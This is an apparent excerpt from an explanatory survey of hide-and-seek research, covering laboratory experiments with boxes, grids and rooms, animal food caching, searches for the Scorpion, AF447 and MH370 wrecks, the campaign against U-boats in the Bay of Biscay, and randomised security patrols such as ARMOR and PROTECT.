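Crawford and Iriberri proposed that players think about their opponents, but only a few steps ahead. In their model, people start by imagining a naive level 0 player who goes for whatever stands out, choosing the ends most often, then the B, and the middle A least. A level 1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level 2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. When several boxes are equally good, a player picks among them at random.

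| Level | Hider chooses | Searcher chooses | Estimated share of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle A | Either end | 19% |
| 2 | B or middle A | Middle A | 32% |
| 3 | B or either end | B or middle A | 24% |
| 4 | Either end | B or either end | 25% |

In the model, all the level 1 hiders and half the level 2 hiders choose the middle A, a total of 35% of hiders. All the level 2 searchers and half the level 3 searchers choose it, a total of 44% of searchers. The observed figures are 37% and 46%. The model therefore predicts that searchers choose the middle A more often than hiders, even though it assumes that both reason in the same way and are split between the levels in the same proportions.

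After the Ukrainian presidential candidate Viktor Yushchenko was poisoned, someone commented that no government would try to kill an opponent at a meeting with government officials. Crawford and Iriberri use this comment as their example and point out that a level 1 poisoner thinks this way. A level 3 poisoner, who expects investigators to reason like this, would choose that meeting.

An equilibrium model can fit the data slightly better if it assumes that searchers enjoy opening boxes that stand out and hiders dislike using them. But the hiders' dislike must be almost twice as strong as the searchers' liking, and nobody has explained why. The model of levels better predicted how people first played a card game devised by Barry O'Neill, which has different winning combinations.

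### Is the naive player plausible?

This explanation depends on what the naive player does, which researchers cannot observe. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, looked for this behavior in other games. They used 36 rows of four or eight boxes. Each row had an odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". One group of 80 students played games in which both partners won if they chose the same box, and games in which both won if they chose different boxes. Another 200 students played hide-and-seek.

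Students trying to match chose the odd box 79% of the time with four boxes and 76% with eight. If the theory is right, this means the naive player favours the odd box. Students in the other three roles (hiders, searchers and those trying not to match) should then together choose it at least 31% of the time with four boxes and 28% with eight, after allowing for mistakes. They chose it 22% and 16% of the time.

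| Role | Odd box chosen, out of four | Odd box chosen, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 25% | 12.5% |
| Hiders | 15% | 9% |
| Searchers | 28% | 25% |

The searchers' advantage doesn't appear here either. In the games most like A, B, A, A, hiders chose the middle box 26% of the time and searchers 33%. If each side used the two ends equally, these frequencies give the searcher a 24% chance of winning, slightly less than in equilibrium.

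Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also argued that the model of levels is too flexible. They counted 18 possible patterns, based on which box each side likes best and which side likes its favourite more, and found that plausible versions of the model could produce seven of them.

Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that even a naive person can tell a game of meeting from a game of hiding. People who want to match often ask which choice would work best if both made it, which differs from trying to outguess an opponent. He also objected to counting patterns as if each were equally likely, because rival theories can't explain why searchers favour the middle box more than hiders do. But he accepted that no single level-k model covers all these games, and called for a hybrid.

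The reply does not resolve a more direct problem with the explanation. *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k* (Wolff, 2017) reports nine experiments that measured which boxes stand out to people. The answers were broadly similar across experiments, but none resembled the pattern the explanation needs.

Even so, something about facing a thinking opponent seems to cause the uneven choices. In *Strategic Reasoning in Hide-and-Seek Games*, Heinrich and Wolff had people play against an opponent who was forced to use the equilibrium probabilities, and people spread their choices almost evenly. People's mistake in the ordinary game is therefore in what they expect the other person to do, as Crawford and Iriberri had suggested, even if the naive player is the wrong starting point.

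### Hiding in a picture

Researchers can measure what stands out separately instead of guessing. Li and Camerer (2021), in *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games*, used an algorithm trained on records of where people look in the first few seconds of viewing a picture. It scores every point in a new picture for salience, which is how strongly the point attracts the eye.

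In one study, 151 people played hide-and-seek in photographs and paintings. Each player had six seconds to click on a point, and the computer drew a circle around it. The searcher won if the searcher's circle overlapped the hider's. Searchers won 9% of the time, compared with the 7.1% expected if players chose at random.

On a scale where random clicking averages 0.5, hiders chose points with an average salience of 0.53 and searchers 0.61. People trying to match each other averaged 0.87. Hiders tried to avoid the most eye-catching places but didn't avoid them enough, and the searchers' extra wins came mainly from cases where both players clicked on the most salient tenth of the picture. Neither paying ten times as much nor removing the time limit changed the searchers' success.

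In the row of boxes, hiders and seekers were both drawn to the place that supposedly stands out least, while in the pictures both were drawn to places that stand out most. A model of levels can fit both results if people reason less in one setting than in the other, but its critics object to this kind of flexibility.

Li and Camerer's estimates show that the choices reveal little about how deeply players reason. In one version of their model, about 67% of hiders and 90% of searchers click on whatever attracts them. In another version, which fits about as well, the figures are 29% and 17%, and most players think two or three steps ahead. However, the first version, with its settings fixed by the hide-and-seek data, predicted choices in the matching game only about 10% less well than when Li and Camerer fitted it to matching data.

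Practice doesn't necessarily bring people to equilibrium. In *Hide and Seek in Arizona* (2003), by Rosenthal, Shachat and Walker, people played a simple version of the game many times, and their choices still departed from the equilibrium in ways that depended on their role. Each player's successive choices were also positively correlated, so an opponent who noticed could have used the last choice to help predict the next.

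### Hiding under the floor of a room

A room has more hiding places than a row of boxes, and the searcher has to walk between them. In *Not All Locations Are Created Equal*, Legge, Spetch and colleagues (2012) asked each student to hide three objects under floor tiles so that another person would have trouble finding them, and to search for three objects that someone else had hidden. In the first experiment, 102 students used a real room with 71 tiles and 141 used a virtual copy with 73.

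Students chose tiles in the corners and along the edges more often when searching than when hiding, and tiles in the middle less often. When searching, they also started nearer the door and kept their first three choices closer together than when hiding. Searchers thus tended to neglect the middle of the room, where people often hid things.

Two more experiments, with 398 and 394 students in simplified virtual rooms, found the same contrast between corners and middle. Some of these rooms had a window or a dark corner. Hiders avoided the tiles near the window, but searchers ignored the window. When the dark corner was straight ahead of the door, it attracted searchers but not hiders. Legge and colleagues suggest that people overthink where others hide things. Western scrub jays hide food in the shade, but the students mostly didn't hide things in the dark.

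In the last experiment, searchers had only three looks. They went farther from the door than hiders did and spread their looks more widely, reversing the earlier result. This is reasonable because a searcher who can check many tiles loses little by starting at the door and working her way in. She saves walking and will eventually reach the far tiles. A searcher with three looks would not reach them that way, so the order of her looks matters less than which tiles she picks.

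These habits are regular enough for a computer model to imitate. In *A Generative Computational Model for Human Hide and Seek Behavior*, Cenkner, Bulitko and Spetch trained a model on adults' choices and ran it in a new virtual room. A panel of judges could not tell its behaviour from a person's.

### Hiding from a rival and hiding for a partner

Wilke, Minich and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Hide and Seek*, gave students a grid of 100 squares and asked each to hide 50 tokens in it for the next student to find. The searcher gained a dollar for each token and lost a dollar for each empty square she opened, and had to continue until she found all 50. The hider received 50 dollars minus the searcher's earnings in the competitive version, and the same amount as the searcher in the collaborative version. The first experiment had 158 students and the second had 135, and a lottery chose four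 students in each to receive their winnings.

Wilke and colleagues described the patterns by the chance that one of two neighbouring squares holds a token and the other is empty. This chance is about 0.5 if the tokens are scattered at random, lower if they are in clumps, and higher if they are spread evenly.

| First experiment | Competitive | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that neighbouring squares differ | 0.63 | 0.35 |
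| Squares opened to find all the tokens | 96.6 | 62.1 |
| Searcher's earnings | $3.38 | $37.92 |
| Time spent hiding | 182 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Tokens the hider could locate afterwards | 31 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

In the collaborative version, 25 of the 79 hiders put all the tokens in a single block. A few arranged them in a perfect chessboard pattern, which is just as easy to search once the searcher recognises it.

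The competitive result is close to the theory. All the squares take equally long to search, so the hider should make every arrangement equally likely. The searcher then needs 50 × 101/51, or 99.0, looks on average to find all 50 tokens. The students' opponents needed 96.6, within 3% of the best a hider can achieve.

However, the hiders spread their tokens more evenly than chance would, probably because they were trying to look random. When Wilke and colleagues showed students three grids, 67% of those in the competitive version picked the evenly spread grid as the most random. Even spacing is predictable in principle, because a token in one square makes a token in the next square less likely. Searchers could have exploited this by moving away after each find, but few did.

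Wilke and colleagues describe an experiment by Cornell and Heth in which children aged six to eight hid 20 marbles among 100 envelopes in a playroom. The younger children put their marbles in one part of the room, and the older ones scattered them. When searching, the younger children tended to look next to the last marble they had found. The older children more often moved elsewhere, but still did no better than chance.

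### Do searchers change their method?

A clean test would have the same people search for randomly placed and deliberately hidden objects, in boxes that differ in quality. The experiments above cover parts of this test.

In the grid experiments, students who expected help opened a square 2.0 steps away on average after finding a token, and 3.5 steps away after an empty square. Students who expected a rival moved 3.2 steps after a find and 3.3 after a miss, so the result of one search hardly affected how far they moved for the next. Some of the difference between the groups may come from what the students found rather than what they expected, since anyone who opens a few squares of a solid block of tokens will soon learn to stay nearby. Different students played the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show one person switching strategies.

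Heinrich and Wolff came closest to comparing a thinking opponent with a random one. But their random opponent used all the boxes equally, so no box was better than another. Any choice would have been consistent with the theory, including the even choices they saw. Their experiment did not test whether people would find and exploit the best box if a machine favoured some boxes over others.

It is unclear how playing one role affects the way people play the other. In the games of Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, searchers who had just played as hiders chose the odd box less often than other searchers, 22% of the time instead of 28% with four boxes and 16% instead of 25% with eight. They seem to have remembered avoiding it themselves. Legge and colleagues found no such effect of hiding on searching, although an earlier, smaller study had. In one of their experiments, however, people who had searched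 first were more likely to hide things in the middle.

### Animals that store food

Many birds and rodents hide food for the winter, and others steal it. Some species keep a single store, which is easy to remember but can be lost all at once. Others, called scatter hoarders, hide small amounts in many places. A scatter hoarder is like the hider of several objects, except that it must later find them itself.

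In the studies that Wilke and colleagues review, spreading food out protects it. In studies of fox squirrels, buried walnuts lasted longer when they were farther apart. Marsh tits store seeds at about the density that keeps losses lowest. Agoutis, large South American rodents, carry seeds farther and space them more widely when there are more competitors around. The idea of attractiveness suggests the same, because a thief finds food more slowly in a patch where less is buried, which makes the patch less worth digging.

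The spacing of food stores, as well as their density, affects how many survive. In a field test by Male and Smulders, seed-eating birds searched for food in artificial stores that were clumped, randomly placed or evenly spaced. After three days, 56% of the evenly spaced stores remained, compared with 40% of the clumped ones.

Food hidden in clumps is more likely to be stolen because thieves search near their last find. This habit works well for food that nobody hid, since seeds and insects usually occur in patches, but it helps little against a hoarder that has spread out its stores. The thief makes the same mistake as the woman who searches for stolen keys as though she had mislaid them. The habit may still be sensible overall, because if most of the food a bird finds was never hidden, searching this way can yield more than a cautious method.

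The evidence therefore supports the models' exact probabilities less well than their general principle that a hider should leave no place much more rewarding to search than another. In equilibrium, a hoarder with equally good places would scatter food at random, so some stores would be side by side by chance. Even spacing works better than this only because real thieves keep searching near a find, and it would lose its advantage if they learned to move on.

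Hoarders also face two problems that the box games leave out. Carrying food farther leaves less time to collect it, and a scattered store is harder to remember. Species that scatter their food tend to have better spatial memory than similar species that don't store any. Students in the grid experiments also had trouble remembering. Those who hid tokens from a rival later located only 31 of 50, when guessing would have found 25. Telling students in advance that they would have to find the tokens again did not significantly change their hiding patterns, but unlike hoarders, whose survival may depend on remembering, they earned nothing for it.

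None of this tests Gal and Casas's model of prey hiding from a predator, because a buried nut can't escape when a thief finds it. To check in the field whether prey switch to their safest refuge as abruptly as the model predicts, biologists would need to know how often a predator catches the prey it finds in each refuge and how many refuges it can visit before giving up.

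## Real searches for lost craft and for evaders

We need records of real searches to learn whether planners can assign useful probabilities to a wreck's possible locations, and how a determined opponent responds when a search changes. Experiments with tokens and boxes can't show either.

### Scenarios for a lost submarine

The American nuclear submarine *Scorpion* sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy found the wreck in late October, southwest of the Azores and about 3,000 metres down, using search equipment towed by the ship *Mizar*. *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search Era* (Brundage, 1988) gives the history of that equipment, which the Navy also used to search for the submarine *Thresher* and the hydrogen bomb lost off Spain.

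John Craven, who had worked on the bomb search, led the analysis. His group had no record of similar losses, so it started from scenarios of what might have happened. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) describes nine scenarios, each weighted by how credible it seemed. A computer simulated each one many times, and the weighted results gave each grid cell its starting probability.

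During the search, analysts aboard kept calculating the chance that the work done so far in each cell would have found the wreck if it were there. They used these figures to update the map and recommend where to search next. Combined with the starting probabilities, the figures also gave the overall chance that the search would have found the wreck by then, which is the quantity Koopman's searcher maximises.

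The wreck lay within 240 metres of the cell with the highest starting probability. That is impressive, but it is one case, and many other sets of weights would have put the highest probability in the same place.

### Four failed searches for Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, worked out from the aircraft's last automatic messages that it had come down within 74 km of its last known position, a circle of about 17,000 square km. Four searches failed to find the wreck.

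| Dates | Method | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 June 2009 | Aircraft and ships looking for floating debris | The surface around the last known position |
| 10 June to 10 July 2009 | Two ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons | Along the planned route |
| August 2009 | Towed sonar | A rectangle to the south |
| April and May 2010 | Towed and robotic sonar | A rectangle to the north-west, then areas south and west of it |

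Crews found debris and bodies on the sixth day, but these had drifted too long to mark the crash site. Oceanographers later traced them backwards through estimated currents, discarded the tracks that looked like outliers, and drew the 2010 rectangle. They gave it a 95% probability of containing the wreck, but the wreck was outside it.

The BEA then asked a group of search analysts for a new map. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues describe combining three scenarios. The first, weighted 0.35, spread the probability evenly over the circle. The second, also weighted 0.35, was based on nine earlier accidents in which a crew lost control at cruising height, and concentrated the probability near the last known position. The third, weighted 0.30, used the drift of the bodies.

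They updated this mixture after each failed search in turn. The surface search puzzled them, because under their assumptions it was unlikely to go six days without finding debris. They therefore allowed a 70% chance that it had been useless for some unknown reason, so its failure could cut the weight of any location by at most 30%.

### The silent beacons

The analysts thought the beacon search was much more likely to have detected the wreck. Ships had passed within 1,730 metres of every point in the strip they searched, and the analysts estimated a 0.9 probability of detecting a working beacon at that range. Data from earlier crashes suggested that each of the two beacons had survived with probability 0.8. The chance of detecting at least one was 0.92 if the beacons survived independently and 0.72 if they always shared the same fate. The analysts gave the second case three times the weight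 of the first, which produced an overall probability of 0.77. They therefore multiplied the probability of every place in the strip by 0.23, the chance of detecting neither beacon.

The wreck was in that strip. When the BEA later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it made no sound, so both beacons had probably failed in the crash. In that case the silence was not evidence about location, and the correct factor was 1. Using 0.23 cut the strip's probability, relative to the rest of the circle, to less than a quarter of what it should have been.

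The analysts doubted the beacons and drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck after one week, on 3 April, under about 4,000 metres of water.

Stone and colleagues write that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of location and beacon failure together. By their figures, the chance that both beacons were dead was 0.16 before any search. As a simplified example, suppose the wreck was in the strip with probability 0.6, and sonar later covered everywhere else with a 0.9 chance of detection.

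| | Wreck in the strip | Both beacons dead |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| After the beacon search fails | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| After sonar fails everywhere else | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Planners would get the same middle column from the factor of 0.23, so the joint calculation doesn't correct the map. But the calculation does show them how much to doubt the beacons, as *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) points out. The mistake was in the inputs, mainly the confidence that at least one beacon had survived.

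Planners would have made a worse mistake if they had ruled out the strip because someone had already searched it. Failed searches elsewhere could then never have raised its probability above zero, and Welsh notes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the wreck would have stayed lost.

Stone and colleagues believe that planning the 2010 search without these methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. They may be right, though by 2011 a planner using no formulas might also have noticed that nobody had searched the middle of the circle with sonar.

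### MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard. The main evidence of its route is a handful of automatic exchanges with a satellite. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) notes in *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017) that this kind of data was never meant for tracking aircraft. The data place the aircraft, at its last exchange, somewhere on a long arc across the southern Indian Ocean.

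Australian defence scientists simulated flights under five autopilot settings, which they first treated as equally likely. The satellite data favoured two of them, and these led to the southern part of the search area. The ATSB tested its sonar on targets placed on the seabed and required it to detect an object of two cubic metres. By January 2017 its ships had covered 120,000 square km without finding the wreck.

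The ATSB's *MH370 – First Principles Review* (2016) put the chance that the sonar would have detected the debris in the main area at more than 95%. Finding nothing there therefore made the other autopilot settings more likely, and those flight paths end farther north. Debris that had washed up around the western Indian Ocean also pointed there, most consistently to a stretch near latitude 35° south. The experts chose a further 25,000 square km and concluded that searching it would exhaust all the prospective areas.

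In 2018 the company Ocean Infinity searched that area and continued north. The ATSB's *MH370 search overview* puts the total area searched by then at close to 200,000 square km. *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (AFP, 2026) reports that Ocean Infinity returned in December 2025 and stopped in January without finding the wreck. Its ship resumed work on 6 December 2026, for 60 days of searching with breaks for weather. The company gets $70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise. *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (Schuler, 2026) gives the target area as 15,000 square km, while *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (Gartland, 2026) gives 7,429.

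When a sonar search fails, either the map put the wreck in the wrong place or the sonar missed it. Suppose that planners were 95% sure that the wreck lay in the area they searched and 95% sure that the sonar would detect it there. After the search fails, the probability is 0.51 that the wreck is somewhere else and 0.49 that the sonar missed it. If they were 99% sure of the sonar, the probability that the wreck is somewhere else would be 0.84. So whether to search new ground or go over the old depends on a few points of confidence in the equipment, which are very hard to check. The 2016 review's updated map removed the searched areas altogether, which amounts to assuming that sonar never misses.

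The map has several weak points. The planned search width depends on evidence that the aircraft was descending steeply and out of control near the arc. An aircraft that glided could have come down much farther from it. The drift evidence is also open to dispute. The ATSB's review argued against latitudes from 25° to 32° south because aircraft had seen no debris there in the weeks after the crash, but *Markov-chain-inspired search for MH370* (2019) estimated a crash site at 31° south. That estimate treats each piece of debris as drifting independently, but pieces that start together share the same currents for a while, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated.

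The search for MH370 is unusual because its failure has been widely followed. Successful searches are more likely to produce a paper, often by the people who planned them, while most unsuccessful ones end without one. To learn whether planners' probabilities are accurate, someone would have to collect many searches, including abandoned ones, and check whether places given a probability of 0.3 held the wreck about three times in ten.

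### Aircraft against U-boats

Unlike wrecks, the German submarines that British aircraft hunted in the Bay of Biscay responded to changes in the search. From 1940 the submarines used ports in occupied France and crossed the Bay to reach the Atlantic. They moved slowly under water and had to surface to recharge their batteries, and the aircraft tried to catch them when they did.

At first the U-boats surfaced at night, when aircrews could hardly see them. In June 1942 the British introduced the Leigh Light, a searchlight that a radar-equipped aircraft switched on for the last mile of its approach. The radar scientist Bernard Lovell recalled in *The Radar Battle of the Bay of Biscay* (1945) that about 20 night sightings in June and July were enough to make the U-boats surface by day instead. This was more dangerous for them than surfacing at night, because few aircraft carried the light and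 most patrols flew in daylight.

That autumn the U-boats got receivers that detected the radar, and they went back to surfacing at night. In March 1943 the British switched to a shorter wavelength that the receivers couldn't pick up. The U-boats again surfaced by day, now with orders to shoot back, and the patrols had their best months. In the summer Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, told their crews to stay submerged as much as they could.

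McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, measures the patrols by the "sweep rate" that wartime analysts devised. It is the number of sightings divided by both the hours flown and the number of U-boats per square mile, so it adjusts for the amount of flying and the number of targets. The rates below use his figures from Dönitz's war diary.

| Month | What the U-boats were doing | Hours flown | Sightings | Square miles swept per hour |
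|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1942 | Surfacing by day to avoid the Leigh Light | 4,100 | 39 | 213 |
| October 1942 | Using the new receivers | 4,100 | 18 | 61 |
| May 1943 | Surfacing by day to avoid the new radar | 5,350 | 98 | 210 |
| August 1943 | Staying submerged as much as possible | 7,000 | 7 | 24 |

The British were also reading German radio messages for much of 1943, and long summer days help lookouts. McCue removed the yearly cycle from the figures and found that they still rose and fell with new equipment and tactics. On average, the gain from an innovation by either side disappeared within two months.

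Allied analysts also worked out how to stop the U-boats from gaining by these switches. They divided flying between day and night so that an hour on the surface was equally dangerous in both. This is the searcher's strategy from the one-look game, with day and night as the boxes. For December 1942, McCue's formula assigns 79% of the flying to nighttime, which made up only 66% of the time, because searching was less effective at night. The receivers had weakened radar, and crews had few other ways to find U-boats in the dark.

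By August 1943 a U-boat that had once crossed in about 42 hours needed about 125, which left it less time to attack ships in the Atlantic. The patrols seemed to be achieving very little by then, but McCue concludes that they were effective largely because they made the crossing slow. An analyst who counted only sightings would have recorded this change in the U-boats' behaviour as a failure of the patrols.

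### A hider who watches first

Dönitz had to infer the British methods from his losses, whereas someone planning an attack on an airport can spend weeks watching where the police set up checkpoints.

In a zero-sum game, watching the searcher doesn't help the hider if she already plays optimally. In the one-look game, a hider who watches long enough to learn that she opens box A one time in three still faces a 4/15 chance of being found in either box. If he watches too briefly and estimates one-half, his chance of being found is still 4/15.

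The searcher's mixed strategy already allows for a hider who knows it and responds as well as he can, so she could publish it without doing worse. It is therefore optimal whether or not he watches her, provided that he never sees the draw itself and that she makes a new, independent draw each day. If Tuesday's choice depended on Monday's, watching on Monday would help him.

The argument fails if his gain isn't her loss. Suppose she can guard one of two terminals, and he gains 4 from attacking an unguarded terminal and nothing from attacking a guarded one. A successful attack would cost her 10 at the first terminal and only 2 at the second. If he can't watch her, in equilibrium she guards each terminal half the time, he attacks the first terminal one time in six, and she loses 1.67 on average. If he can watch her, she guards the first terminal 51% of the time. He sees that the second is slightly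 safer for him and always attacks it, so her average loss is only 1.02. Being watched helps her because she can steer him to the terminal where he does less harm.

Her probabilities barely change in this example. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues proved in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011) that in a broad class of guarding games, the best mixture for a guard who is being watched is also an equilibrium strategy when nobody can watch her. In those games, a guard who isn't sure whether she is being watched can use the same plan either way.

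### Checkpoints and harbour patrols

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use such a plan in August 2007. They had too few officers to check cars on every road into the airport, or to keep dogs in every terminal. ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California, uses their estimates of how much an attack on each target would harm them and benefit an attacker. It calculates how often to cover each target and then draws a schedule at random. As with the guard of three rooms in an earlier section, the more valuable places get more cover, but never on a predictable schedule.

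The US Coast Guard adopted a related program, PROTECT, in Boston in 2011 and later in New York. It chooses patrol routes around a harbour, including what the crew does at each stop. Its designers assumed an imperfect attacker, who is more likely to choose a better target but sometimes chooses a worse one, as people do in experiments.

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, compared ARMOR's schedules with uniformly random ones using the payoffs in their own model, so the result depends on how accurate those payoffs are. Reports on the system also list guns that officers found at the checkpoints, but nobody knows how many they would have found under the old schedule. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) compared patrol records from Boston before and after PROTECT was introduced. The old patrols had followed a weekly pattern that an observer could have learned, and the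 new ones were much less regular. A Coast Guard team playing attackers judged the new patrols a better deterrent, and local boat operators thought there were more patrols, though the number of boats was the same.

These are reasonable things to measure, and they support the claim that the schedules became harder to predict. It is harder to tell whether the schedules prevented an attack, because attacks on any one airport or harbour are so rare. Suppose that a site would suffer one attack every 20 years on average without the program, and that the program halves the rate. The probability of ten years without an attack would then be 0.78 with the program and 0.61 without it, so a quiet decade would be only slight evidence that the program works. The site would also have no record of attackers who gave up or went to another city.
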